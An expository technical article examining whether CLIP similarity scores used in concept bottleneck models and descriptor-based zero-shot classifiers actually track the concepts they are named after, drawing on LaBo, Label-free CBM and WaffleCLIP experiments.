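# Do CLIP similarity scores reflect the concepts they are named after?

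## What a CLIP concept score is and how classifiers use it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that measures how well a piece of text fits an image. OpenAI trained it on a web-scale collection of captioned images and released it in 2021. It accepts any image and any phrase, including phrases that no dataset has used as a label, and returns one number for the pair.

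Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks reach their outputs, soon began using CLIP similarity scores as concept scores. For example, the similarity between a photograph of a bird and the phrase "curved beak" can be read as a measure of how much the photograph shows a curved beak. A classifier that predicts species from concept scores alone seems to explain its own predictions, because the scores for "curved beak", "white belly" and so on can be read as its reasons. This explanation is correct only if the "curved beak" score tracks curved beaks. The score might instead track the species, the background or some unnamed mixture, and the classifier could still be accurate.

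### How CLIP compares an image with a phrase

CLIP consists of two encoders. The image encoder turns an image $I$ into a vector $f(I)$, a list of several hundred numbers. The text encoder turns a phrase $T$ into a vector $g(T)$ of the same length. The concept score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s(I,T)=\frac{f(I)\cdot g(T)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert\,\lVert g(T)\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means that they are perpendicular, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that CLIP scales every vector to length 1. The denominator is therefore 1, and the score is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

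The image encoder produces one vector per image without access to the phrase. The same vector is used to score "curved beak", "long tail" and every other phrase, so no step of the computation searches the image for a beak.

A score can range from −1 to 1, but in practice scores fall in a narrow band. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, give a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for a given dataset and concept. Many papers multiply the score by 100. On that scale, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, report averages from about 12.7 to 19.4 for groups of photographs of birds, monuments and everyday objects.

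The modality gap, which is the separation between CLIP's image vectors and its text vectors, helps explain why even good matches score so low. The two kinds of vector occupy distinct regions of the shared space. On 5,000 captioned photographs, Liang and colleagues found a distance of 0.82 between the centre of the image vectors and the centre of the caption vectors, where every vector has length 1.

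Phrases, by contrast, lie close to other phrases. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.69 between pairs of concept phrases in one version of CLIP. So two phrases with little in common are typically much closer to each other than a phrase is to a photograph that clearly shows what it describes.

### Why no score means "present"

A user of concept scores would like a cut-off, with the concept in the image above it and not in the image below it. CLIP's training does not supply one. At each step CLIP receives a batch of images and captions and learns to pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. For image $i$ the probability of caption $j$ is

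$$p(j\mid i)=\frac{e^{100\,s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{100\,s_{ik}}}$$

where the factor 100 comes from a scaling constant that CLIP learned during training. Add 0.05 to every score in the batch, and every term above and below the line grows by the same factor, $e^5$. The factor cancels and the probability stays where it was. The training loss therefore rewards the right differences between scores and is indifferent to their common level. The formula also explains why a narrow band is enough for good classification: one extra point on the scale multiplied by 100 raises the odds of a caption by a factor of about 2.7.

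Methods that need a reference point for high and low scores have to take it from their dataset. Bénard and colleagues remark that it is hard to tell whether a raw score is high or low for a specific image, so they rescale each concept's scores so that the lowest-scoring training image gets 0 and the highest gets 1. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which uses chest X-rays and a medical relative of CLIP, instead clusters each concept's scores into two groups and treats the concept as present in the upper group and absent in the lower. Neither procedure can detect that a concept is missing from the whole dataset, because some image always scores highest and two-group clustering always returns an upper group.

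### Zero-shot classification

One use of CLIP needs no absolute level. Zero-shot classification sorts images into classes without any training images for those classes. The user writes a class prompt for each class, for example "A photo of a waffle.", and chooses the class $c$ whose prompt $T_c$ scores highest:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{c}\; s(I,T_c)$$

Suppose an image's similarity, multiplied by 100, is 27 with the waffle prompt and 25 with the pancake prompt. The classifier picks waffle because its score is higher, and a softmax over the two scores gives waffle a probability of 88%. Scores of 17 and 15 would give the same result because the difference is the same. Some classifiers add descriptors such as "which has a round shape" to the class prompts, but they still pick the class with the highest score.

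Zero-shot classification compares several phrases on one image. Concept scores must also be comparable across images for the same phrase, so a bird with a curved beak should score higher on "curved beak" than a bird without one. CLIP trains on both kinds of comparison, but with whole captions rather than names of body parts. Its success at naming objects is not in itself evidence that its attribute scores can be compared across images.

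### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first computes scores for named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, write it as three functions in a row:

$$\hat{y}=h(g(\phi(x)))$$

Here the backbone $\phi$ turns the image $x$ into a vector of features, the concept layer $g$ turns the features into concept scores, and the final layer $h$ turns the scores into a class. (This $g$ is not CLIP's text encoder.) The final layer is usually linear, in which case each concept contributes its score times a weight. A user can inspect these contributions, or overwrite a wrong score and see how the prediction changes.

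The first models of this type learned the concept layer from human labels. CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, has labels for 312 attributes on every photograph, such as whether the wing is blue. That makes about 3.7 million labels, and few datasets have anything comparable. A label-free concept bottleneck uses CLIP scores instead. This takes very little effort and works for any list of phrases, but it leaves no human labels to check the scores against.

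### LaBo feeds raw scores to a linear classifier

The simpler way to build such a model is to use CLIP's scores as they are. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) does this with a system called LaBo. LaBo gets its concepts from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, using prompts such as "describe what the axolotl looks like". GPT-3 writes 500 sentences per class. A second language model cuts the sentences into short phrases, such as "brown head with white stripes" for a sparrow, and a string search deletes the class name.

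LaBo then selects a fixed number of phrases for each class. It maximises a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{F}(C_y)=\alpha\sum_{c\in C_y}D(c)+\beta\sum_{c_1\in S_y}\max_{c_2\in C_y}\cos(c_1,c_2)$$

$S_y$ is the full list of candidate phrases for class $y$, and $C_y$ is the set of selected phrases. $D(c)$ measures how well phrase $c$ separates the classes. To compute it, LaBo averages the phrase's score over the training images of each class, divides each average by the sum of the averages, and takes the negative entropy of the result, which is high when a few classes account for most of the total. The other term rewards variety because it grows when every candidate is similar to at least one selected phrase. LaBo selects phrases greedily, one at a time.

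The selection does not check whether the images show what a phrase describes. $D(c)$ is high for any phrase whose scores differ between classes, whatever the cause. A phrase that CLIP links to woodpeckers because of how people write about them can have as high a $D(c)$ as one that CLIP links to them because of a red head.

LaBo trains only its final layer. The concept scores need no training because they are the dot products of CLIP's image vector with the phrase vectors. Yang and colleagues pass the final layer's weights through a softmax, which makes them all positive, so a high concept score can never count directly against a class. They start each weight at a higher value if GPT-3 wrote the phrase for that class.

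Yang and colleagues compare LaBo with a linear probe, a linear classifier that works directly on CLIP's image vectors and has no concepts. Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo reaches 63.4% accuracy with one training image per class, and the probe 51.7%. With all training images, the probe does better, at 87.4% against LaBo's 85.7%. Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3's phrases are a good guide to what matters in recognising a class. The result shows that the phrases help to find the right class when training images are scarce, but not whether they help because they describe visible attributes or because their vectors lie near the vector of the class name.

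### Label-free CBM trains a layer to copy CLIP's scores

LaBo needs CLIP's image encoder as its backbone. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Label-free CBM, a method designed to turn any image network into a concept bottleneck.

For every class, the method prompts GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. The features listed for "goldfish" include "bright orange color" and "a long, flowing tail". Because the prompts also cover surroundings, the bottleneck contains context by design as well as attributes of the object. Each prompt includes two worked examples and is run twice.

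Five filters then shorten the list. Oikarinen and colleagues demonstrate them on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes of animals and vehicles, starting with a list of 177 concepts.

| What the filter removes | Rule | Removed for CIFAR-10 | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long phrases | More than 30 characters | 3 | 174 |
| Near-copies of a class name | Text similarity above 0.85 | 10, among them "a cat" and "truck driver" | 164 |
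| Near-copies of another concept | Text similarity above 0.9 | 10, among them "a street" (close to "a road") | 154 |
| Concepts with low CLIP scores in the training images | Average of the five highest scores below 0.25 | 7, among them "legs" and "a mechanic" | 147 |
| Concepts that the trained layer copies badly | Similarity to CLIP's scores below 0.45 | 5, among them "a wheel" and "a house" | 142 |

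The CIFAR-10 model in the main experiments has 128 concepts, which came from a different run of GPT-3. The filter meant to keep class names out of the concepts compares only wording, and in the ImageNet model it let through "a poodle" even though "Toy Poodle" is a class.

Oikarinen and colleagues intend the CLIP-score filter to remove concepts that are missing from the training images, yet it removed "legs" and "long legs" from a dataset full of horses, deer and dogs. They also had to change the cut-off between datasets, using 0.25 for CIFAR-10, 0.26 for CUB and 0.28 for ImageNet. They explain that CLIP gives lower scores to CIFAR's low-resolution images and that larger datasets tend to produce higher top scores. Whether "legs" passes a fixed cut-off therefore depends on resolution, dataset size and phrasing as well as on whether the images show legs.

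The next step trains the concept layer. For every training image and every concept on the list, the method computes CLIP's score and stores it in a table $P$ with one row per image and one column per concept. The backbone, which may be any network, supplies a feature vector for each image. The concept layer is a matrix with one row per concept, and the product of a row with the feature vector gives the output of one artificial neuron. Training adjusts the rows until the outputs of neuron $i$ over all training images, $q_i$, resemble CLIP's scores for concept $i$, the column $P_{:,i}$. The measure of resemblance is

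$$\text{sim}(t_i,q_i)=\frac{\bar q_i^{\,3}\cdot \bar P_{:,i}^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q_i^{\,3}\rVert\,\lVert \bar P_{:,i}^{\,3}\rVert}$$

where $t_i$ is the concept phrase, the bar means that the values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the method cubes every entry. Standardising removes the common level of the scores, so the neuron learns only how the images rank and how far apart they are. Cubing gives extreme images most of the influence: an image two standard deviations above the mean enters with the value 8, an image one standard deviation above it with the value 1.

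In this step, the neuron is trained only on CLIP's scores. It will track curved beaks if CLIP's scores for "curved beak" do. If those scores track certain species instead, the neuron will too, and the filter meant to remove poorly matched neurons will keep it, because the filter measures agreement with CLIP rather than with the photographs.

Finally, the method trains a linear layer from the concept neurons to the classes. Training minimizes the usual classification error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero. Oikarinen and colleagues set the penalty's strength so that each class keeps 25 to 35 concepts, out of 4,505 in the ImageNet model. Accuracy is modestly lower than the original network's, at 72.0% compared with 76.1% on ImageNet and 74.3% compared with 76.7% on CUB.

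Accuracy is a poor test of the concept list. On CIFAR-10, the model with all five filters reaches 86.3% accuracy, and a model with no filters reaches 86.6%. In the unfiltered model, the three largest weights for the class "automobile" belong to "cars", "car" and "a car", and "a bed" also has a small positive weight. These weights don't adequately explain why an image shows a car, even though the unfiltered model is slightly more accurate.

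### A worked example

This example uses a photograph of a lemon, two classes and three concepts. The numbers are invented, but the weights follow the pattern of the ImageNet model, in which "citrus fruit" counts towards both orange and lemon, and the colour concepts separate them. The example assumes that the concept neurons match CLIP's scores perfectly. Label-free CBM standardises each concept's score using its mean and standard deviation (SD) over the training images, then multiplies the result by the class weight.

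| Concept | Score × 100 | Training mean (SD) | Standardised | Contribution to "lemon" | Contribution to "orange" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a citrus fruit | 22 | 16 (3) | +2.0 | 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.20 | 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.20 |
| a yellow colour | 20 | 17 (2) | +1.5 | 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 | −0.3 × 1.5 = −0.45 |
| an orange colour | 21 | 22 (2) | −0.5 | −0.4 × −0.5 = 0.20 | 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.40 |
| Sum | | | | 2.75 | 0.35 |

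The model predicts "lemon" with a probability of about 92%. The user sees a bar chart of the largest contributions to the winning class: "a yellow colour" with 1.35, "a citrus fruit" with 1.20 and "NOT an orange colour" with 0.20. Label-free CBM adds the word NOT when the standardised value is negative. In a real case from CUB, the explanation for the prediction "Red headed Woodpecker" is "a red head" and "NOT a rosy breast".

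The raw score for "an orange colour" (21) is higher than the one for "a yellow colour" (20), and the order reverses only when the scores are compared with those of other images. "NOT an orange colour" therefore means that the photograph scores below the average training image for that concept. Depending on the dataset, the concept may still be present. If nearly every training image shows a concept, as with wings in a set of bird photographs, an image with a below-average score probably shows it too.

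The explanation lists "a citrus fruit" as an important reason, although it adds the same amount to the lemon and orange scores and so doesn't help distinguish them.

An explanation in this form can expose mistakes. The model of Oikarinen and colleagues classified an ImageNet photograph of a strainer as a "poke bonnet", a type of hat, with a standardised score of 2.70 for "a hat". When they set that score to zero, the prediction changed to "strainer". A person could find the error because it is easy to check by eye whether a photograph shows a hat.

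### Information leakage and three meanings of "reflects"

Suppose CLIP's score for "a yellow colour" is higher for lemons than for other objects that are just as yellow. The final layer would still give this score a large weight, because it is trained to reduce classification errors, without labels for yellow. The model might then correctly classify an unripe green lemon as "lemon", with the colour yellow as the explanation.

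Information leakage occurs when concept scores contain information that helps predict the class but is not about the concepts the scores are named after. Bénard and colleagues distinguish leaked information that no listed concept covers from information about one concept that appears in another concept's score. With either form, a classifier can be accurate while its explanation is false.

The statement that a score reflects its concept can mean three things:

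1. Presence: the score is higher when the image shows the concept than when it does not.
2. Grounding: the score depends on the image region that shows the concept, so that covering the beak changes the score for "curved beak".
3. Use: the classifier draws on the score as information about the named concept, so that its weight on "curved beak" is a weight on curved beaks.

A score can satisfy the presence claim without being grounded in the concept. For example, a "webbed feet" score that rises whenever a photograph shows water will be higher on average for birds with webbed feet, even if the feet themselves don't affect it. The use claim can fail even when the individual scores are sound. Bénard and colleagues trained an ordinary linear bottleneck on CIFAR-10 with about ten concepts per class and found that "feline", "mammal" and "horse's foot" counted as evidence for the class "frog". Better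 scores for those concepts would not make the explanation sensible, because the problem is how the final layer combines them.

The published experiments test different claims, and a result for one does not carry over to the others. Testing whether a score reflects the presence of a concept requires photographs with and without the concept, preferably from the same class, because otherwise a score that only tracks the class will pass the test. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) describes such a failure, in which the score for "tail" is high on photographs that show only a cat's face.

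Oikarinen and colleagues found more favourable evidence on whether scores reflect a concept's presence in an image. They showed crowd workers the ten highest-scoring images for each concept neuron in their ImageNet model and asked whether the concept matched the images. The average rating was 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for automatically generated descriptions of neurons in an ordinary network. But if all ten images showed lemons, workers would rate "a yellow colour" highly even if the score depended on lemons rather than yellow.

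Testing whether a score is grounded in the image requires changing parts of the image or tracing the score back to them. Testing whether a classifier uses the concepts' meanings requires a different method, such as replacing the concept phrases with random words and measuring how much accuracy drops. If it doesn't drop, the classifier's accuracy does not depend on what the concepts mean, though the scores for the original phrases might still be higher on images that show the concept.

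## Random words in place of class descriptions

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, replaced the single prompt for each class in zero-shot classification with a list of descriptions. They wanted a classifier that could justify its answers as a person does, for example by naming a hen's beak and feathers. Their method uses a language model to write the descriptions and CLIP to score them, and it needs no training images.

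GPT-3 writes a list of descriptors for each class. The prompt is a question about which features are useful for distinguishing, say, a school bus in a photo, and it ends with a hyphen so that GPT-3 answers in bullet points. Each bullet point becomes one descriptor. The school bus list includes "stop sign", and the shoe store and barber shop lists both include "cash register".

Menon and Vondrick then join each descriptor to the class name, as in "hen, which has a beak". They keep the name because descriptors are often relative to the class: a "long tail" on a mouse is shorter than a "short tail" on an elephant. The score of class $c$ for image $I$ is the mean over the class's descriptors:

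$$s(c,I)=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{d\in D_c}s(I,T_{c,d})$$

$D_c$ is the list of descriptors for class $c$, and $T_{c,d}$ is the prompt that joins the class name to descriptor $d$. A class can have the highest score even if the image lacks some of its descriptors, and dividing by the length of the list makes scores comparable between classes with long and short lists.

Menon and Vondrick's project page lists the description scores that make up a class score for "cannoli", multiplied by 100: 27.6 for "chocolate chips", 25.4 for "an Italian pastry", 25.0 for "a tube-shaped shell", 25.0 for "filled with sweetened ricotta" and 24.7 for "made of fried dough". Their mean is 25.54. A user who reads the list to learn why "cannoli" scored as it did will see that "chocolate chips" scored highest.

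Menon and Vondrick call the classifier "explainable by construction" because the class score consists only of descriptor scores. They make the use claim that a user can know that an image got the label "tiger" because "the model saw its stripes rather than its tail".

Accuracy also rose. With ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, it went from 58.46% to 62.97% on ImageNet, a dataset of 1,000 mostly everyday categories. But the prompts behind the lower figure contained only the class name. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with "A photo of a" at the start of every prompt. Accuracy was then 62.01% with the class name alone and 63.12% with GPT-3's descriptions added. The four extra words, which carry no information about any class, therefore raised accuracy by about 3.5 points, and the descriptions raised it by another 1.1.

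The descriptors also vary in quality. GPT-3 described the taste and smell of jackfruit, which a photograph can't show. For "Vespa", a scooter in ImageNet, it described a wasp, the word's meaning in Italian. Roth and colleagues found "webbed feet" among the descriptors for Peking duck, a dish. In a dataset of aircraft, the descriptors for the Airbus A300 included "two lens ports" and "a mode dial", which describe a camera, and one for the Tornado, a fighter jet, was "dark, rotating funnel-shaped cloud". The descriptors still raised accuracy on that dataset from 24.99% to 26.94%.

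### WaffleCLIP

Roth and colleagues tested whether the descriptors need to mean anything. Their method, WaffleCLIP, keeps the sentence pattern and the averaging but replaces each descriptor with random text. A prompt might read "A photo of a waffle, which has foot loud." or "A photo of a waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m." Half of the random descriptors are sequences of real words, and half are sequences of random characters.

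WaffleCLIP generates random sequences whose length matches the average number of words in the dataset's class names and the average number of characters per word, so nobody has to tune the length. Every class gets the same 15 pairs of one word sequence and one character sequence, or 30 descriptors in total. Roth and colleagues averaged each result over seven random seeds, each with a different set of random descriptors.

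They used eight datasets, mostly those of Menon and Vondrick: ImageNet and a newer test set for it, CUB's birds, EuroSAT's satellite images, and collections of scenes, dishes, pets and textures. The supplement to *Waffling around for Performance* adds two other versions of CLIP, the larger ViT-L/14 and ResNet50, which has an older type of image encoder. The average accuracies are:

| Version of CLIP | Plain class prompt | GPT-3 descriptors | Random descriptors |
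|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 57.34% | 58.56% | 58.57% |
| ViT-L/14 | 67.34% | 69.14% | 68.95% |
| ResNet50 | 52.51% | 54.77% | 54.20% |

With ViT-B/32, random descriptors produce the whole gain that GPT-3's descriptors give over the plain prompt. They produce about nine tenths of it with ViT-L/14 and three quarters with ResNet50. The ViT-B/32 result doesn't depend on EuroSAT, the dataset whose results vary most between seeds. Without EuroSAT, the ViT-B/32 averages are 59.71% for the plain prompt, 60.74% for GPT-3's descriptors and 60.61% for random ones.

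Roth and colleagues also tested three further datasets, where random descriptors did better than GPT-3's on flowers (66.27% against 64.01%) and car models (58.91% against 57.08%) but worse on aircraft (25.66% against 26.94%). On car models, GPT-3's descriptors also did worse than the plain prompt, which reached 58.54%. Roth and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 described several BMW models in much the same way, which moved the models' prompt vectors closer together. Random descriptors also beat both GPT-3's descriptors and the plain prompt on sketches, artistic renditions and photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

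Accuracy depends somewhat on the type of nonsense. With ResNet50, random words alone reach 55.24%, above the 54.77% for GPT-3's descriptors. With ViT-L/14, random characters alone reach 68.02%, nearly a percentage point below the mixture of random words and characters. Roth and colleagues use the mixture because it is never far from the best choice.

### Rearranging GPT-3's descriptors

Random strings differ from GPT-3's descriptors in style as well as in relevance. Roth and colleagues therefore ran a second group of experiments that kept GPT-3's phrases and changed only which classes they were assigned to. In the simplest experiment, they pooled all the descriptors for a dataset, drew as many as the average class has, and gave that same set to every class. Every dish in the food dataset then has the same few features, most of which GPT-3 wrote for other dishes.

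The table shows this experiment and its variants, again as averages over eight datasets.

| Descriptors attached to each class | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain class prompt) | 57.34% | 67.34% | 52.51% |
| The class's own list | 58.56% | 69.14% | 54.77% |
| One random draw, the same for all classes | 58.16% | 68.80% | 54.71% |
| The same, with twice as many descriptors | 58.29% | 69.18% | 55.02% |
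| A separate random draw for each class | 56.82% | 67.57% | 53.32% |
| The same, with five times as many descriptors | 58.02% | 68.93% | 54.90% |
| The class's own list with its words shuffled | 57.55% | 67.91% | 54.31% |
| Another class's complete list | 55.03% | 65.69% | 51.72% |

Giving every class the same randomly drawn descriptors keeps most of the gain, and using twice as many matches or beats the correct lists on two of the three versions of CLIP. Accuracy differs by over a point between sharing one draw across all classes and drawing separately for each class, although the phrases come from the same pool and are equally irrelevant. The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether all classes get the same text.

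The shared draw also helps interpret the datasets on which the correct GPT-3 lists beat random strings. On pets the correct lists lead random strings by 0.8 to 1.9 points, depending on the version of CLIP. But a shared draw does about as well as the correct lists (87.04% against 86.54% with ViT-B/32), so the lead probably comes from using ordinary phrases, not from matching features to breeds. On textures the correct lists beat a shared draw with all three versions, which is a small sign that the right description helps, although the difference is well outside the variation between draws only with ViT-L/14 (56.60% against 55.16%).

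### Why irrelevant text raises accuracy

Averaging over prompts was already established before anyone used descriptors. OpenAI wrote 80 templates for ImageNet, including "A tattoo of a" and "in a video game", none of which describes a feature of any class. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which is to fill the class name into every template, average the resulting text vectors, and compare the image with that average. *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2025) reports that the 80 templates raise the accuracy of the ViT-B/16 version on ImageNet from 66.92% to 68.57%.

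Menon and Vondrick distinguish their method from this one. They average similarities, while the older technique averages vectors, and they argue that only a mean of similarities splits into one contribution per descriptor. But the score is a dot product, and the mean of several dot products with an image vector equals the dot product with the mean of the text vectors:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(I)\cdot g(T_k)=f(I)\cdot\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g(T_k)\right)$$

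The two methods differ only in that the older one rescales the mean vector to length 1. The score of any classifier that averages prompts can therefore be broken down into contributions from each prompt, whether the prompts are 80 templates or 30 nonsense strings.

Roth and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging, which they expect to give a better estimate of what the class name means. The following derivation is an illustration of how that could work and does not come from their paper. Write the text vector of a prompt with class $c$ and descriptor $d$ as a sum of three parts:

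$$g(T_{c,d})=a_c+b_d+r_{c,d}$$

The class part $a_c$ depends only on the class, and the descriptor part $b_d$ depends only on the descriptor. The interaction $r_{c,d}$ is the remainder, the effect specific to this combination of descriptor and class name. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) gives some support for the split, since it approximates the vectors of phrases such as "a red bike" by adding one vector for the colour and one for the object.

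Now compare two classes that share the same $K$ descriptors. The difference between their scores is

$$s(c,I)-s(c',I)=f(I)\cdot(a_c-a_{c'})+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{d}f(I)\cdot(r_{c,d}-r_{c',d})$$

The descriptor part cancels because it adds the same amount to both classes, so it cannot affect which class scores higher, however large it is. This leaves the difference between the class parts plus an average of interactions. If the interactions vary independently across descriptors with mean zero, the typical size of their average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so with thirty prompts it is about 18% of its size with one.

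In the following invented example, a classifier with four random descriptors scores a photograph of a waffle. The class parts contribute 27 points for "waffle" and 26 for "pancake".

| Descriptor | Descriptor part | Interaction with "waffle" | Interaction with "pancake" | Score for "waffle" | Score for "pancake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.8 | +0.6 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| foot loud | −2 | +0.9 | −0.4 | 25.9 | 23.6 |
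| jmhj, !J#m | −1 | −0.7 | +0.8 | 25.3 | 25.8 |
| aks@, pg2f | −3 | +0.3 | −0.2 | 24.3 | 22.8 |
| green seven | −2 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 24.9 | 24.2 |
| Mean of the four | −2 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 25.1 | 24.1 |

The plain prompt misclassifies the image because its interaction favours "pancake", while the mean of the four nonsense prompts classifies it correctly. The random text lowers both scores, but it also evens out the interactions, so the scores again show the full one-point difference between the class parts. A bar chart of the contributions to the "waffle" score would put "foot loud" at the top, which would be arithmetically correct but would not explain the classification.

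Two other papers provide independent evidence for the part of the score that classes share and for the interactions between template and class. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (2025) reports that images that match the blank template "a photo of a" well, with no class name filled in, also score higher with the full prompts of all classes, as expected if the classes share a part of the score. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025), which uses SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type as CLIP, reports that individual templates help particular classes in ways that the templates' meaning doesn't predict. Some of these effects may come from labeling errors rather than vision, since odd templates did well on classes with many wrong labels, such as "polecat", where only 32% of ImageNet's labels are correct.

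The split into parts is an approximation, because CLIP scales every text vector to length 1. The interactions are also not fully independent, because all the prompts start with the same words. The experiments of Roth and colleagues still offer a way to check the derivation's predictions.

This explanation predicts, for example, that most of the benefit comes from the first few prompts. Using two prompts instead of one halves the variance of the interaction, while going from 30 to 60 only reduces its size from 18% to 13% of its single-prompt level. Roth and colleagues found that a single pair of random descriptors beats the plain prompt, that 4 to 15 pairs come close to GPT-3's descriptors, and that doubling the usual 15 pairs changes little.

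If every class gets its own random draw, the descriptor parts no longer cancel, and each class receives a random bonus or penalty. Accuracy should fall, and longer lists should raise it again by averaging out these differences. The table above shows both effects. With ViT-B/32, separate draws lower accuracy to 56.82%, and five times as many descriptors bring it back up to 58.02%.

Roth and colleagues also tested adding noise to the vectors. They kept the plain prompt and sampled 30 vectors from a symmetrical distribution centred on its text vector. With very little noise, accuracy equalled that of plain CLIP, and more noise only lowered it. According to the derivation, this is because the noisy vectors average back to the plain prompt's vector, including its interaction, which causes the mistake in the waffle example. To remove an interaction, the classifier needs prompts with different interactions,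 which new text provides.

Averaging doesn't explain everything, however. On eleven datasets with ViT-B/32, the plain prompt reaches 55.01% accuracy, thirty templates drawn from OpenAI's 80 reach 55.58%, and WaffleCLIP reaches 56.31%. The templates and WaffleCLIP use the same number of prompts, so the type of text must also matter. "Tattoo" or "video game" may change the kind of picture CLIP matches to the prompt, and so interact with the class names more strongly than "foot loud" does, but Roth and colleagues don't test this.

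Roth and colleagues also test scoring without averaging, where a class's score is its highest descriptor score instead of the mean. On eleven datasets, accuracy drops from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below the plain prompt. They take this as a sign that CLIP cannot use the descriptors' meaning, because picking the most suitable descriptor should otherwise help. The result is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a maximum gives classes with longer lists more chances to win and lets a single feature decide, even one that several classes share. On pets, the maximum also did better than the mean, at 88.03% against 86.54%.

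### Wrong descriptors do harm

CLIP does use the text after the class name. When Roth and colleagues gave each class another class's complete list of descriptors, ViT-B/32's average accuracy fell from 58.56% to 55.03%, well below its accuracy with the plain prompt.

Swapped lists also do more damage than separate random draws, though the phrases are equally wrong in both cases. The phrases in a random draw come from many classes, so their errors partly cancel out when averaged. But if "ambulance" gets the whole list for "school bus", several phrases move its prompt vector towards school buses, and averaging cannot remove an error that all the prompts share.

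Swapping the descriptor lists between classes lowers accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. With ViT-B/32, accuracy falls by 9.7 points on satellite images, 5.6 on textures and 5.0 on scenes, but only 0.3 on pets. On CUB, a dataset of bird species, accuracy is 52.47% with the correct lists and 52.52% when each species has another's list, and the other two versions of CLIP show the same pattern. Bird descriptions may be too similar for a swap to matter, or CLIP may be unable to use the details in which they differ. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but under either one, the descriptor scores can't be read as the reasons for choosing one species over another.

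Where swapping descriptions does lower accuracy, it's not clear that the attributes are responsible. Roth and colleagues point out that many descriptors contain keywords that belong to a particular class. A list that mentions stop signs and a bus-like shape may pull a prompt towards the class "school bus" whether or not CLIP detects either in the image.

Correct descriptors help much less than wrong ones harm. Compared with using one random draw for all classes, correct lists add 0.4 points with ViT-B/32, while swapped lists subtract 3.1. A likely reason is that the vector for a class name like "waffle" already reflects what waffles usually look like, so "a grid pattern" adds little, whereas a description of a different object adds new, false information.

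Shuffling the words within each class's own list keeps the vocabulary but destroys the phrases. This lowers accuracy to 57.55% with ViT-B/32 and to 67.91% with ViT-L/14, which is still slightly above the plain prompt but below a shared random draw. Shuffled words from the right class are therefore less useful than intact phrases from the wrong classes, as long as all classes share the same phrases.

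Descriptors with equal accuracy can also produce different predictions. Roth and colleagues counted label flips, the images whose prediction changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong when they replace the plain prompt with descriptors. GPT-3's descriptors flip considerably more predictions than random ones, even on datasets where the random ones are more accurate. GPT-3's descriptors evidently correct some predictions and spoil others, and these changes largely cancel out in the average accuracy.

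Mixing GPT-3's descriptors with random text works slightly better than random text alone, as we would expect if the descriptors contribute something that random text doesn't. With half of the descriptors from each source, ViT-L/14 improves from 68.95% to 69.53%. For ViT-B/32, the mixture averages 58.93% in the results that Roth (2023) published with the code, compared with 58.57% for random text.

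### A word that tells CLIP what kind of thing to expect

Some class names are ambiguous. A "boxer" can be a dog or an athlete, and CLIP can match "Peking duck" to images of birds. Roth and colleagues address this by adding a high-level concept to the prompt, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle." The concept is one word or short phrase for a whole dataset. To find it, they show GPT-3 a list of class names and ask what the classes have in common. The answers include "food", "bird", "place", "breed" for the pets and "land use" for the satellite images. A filter discards answers as general as "object", so the two ImageNet datasets and the texture dataset have no concept.

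This single prompt raises the ViT-B/32 average from 57.34% to 58.96%, more than GPT-3's descriptors do, although it changes only five of the eight datasets. Combining random descriptors with high-level concepts gives 59.47%, and adding GPT-3's descriptors raises this to 60.21%. Roth and colleagues present the rise from 58.57% to 60.21% as evidence that GPT-3's descriptors complement random text, but more than half of it comes from the high-level concepts. The larger ViT-L/14 benefits less from the concepts, which raise its average with random descriptors only from 68.95% to 69.12%.

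A high-level concept is the same for every class, so its descriptor part cancels, as derived above. The concept can only help through its interaction with the class name, by changing how CLIP encodes "boxer" differently from how it encodes "Siamese". Averaging over random text removes these interactions, but a well-chosen word produces a useful one.

To check that the meaning of the word matters, Roth and colleagues exchanged the concepts between datasets. The results, for ViT-B/32, are mixed:

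| Dataset | Plain prompt | Its own concept | Best of the four wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes | 82.59% | 84.66% ("food") | 83.35% ("place") |
| Pets | 85.06% | 86.73% ("breed") | 83.65% ("bird") |
| Scenes | 39.12% | 39.31% ("place") | 38.71% ("land use") |
| Satellite images | 40.78% | 48.86% ("land use") | 47.81% ("food") |
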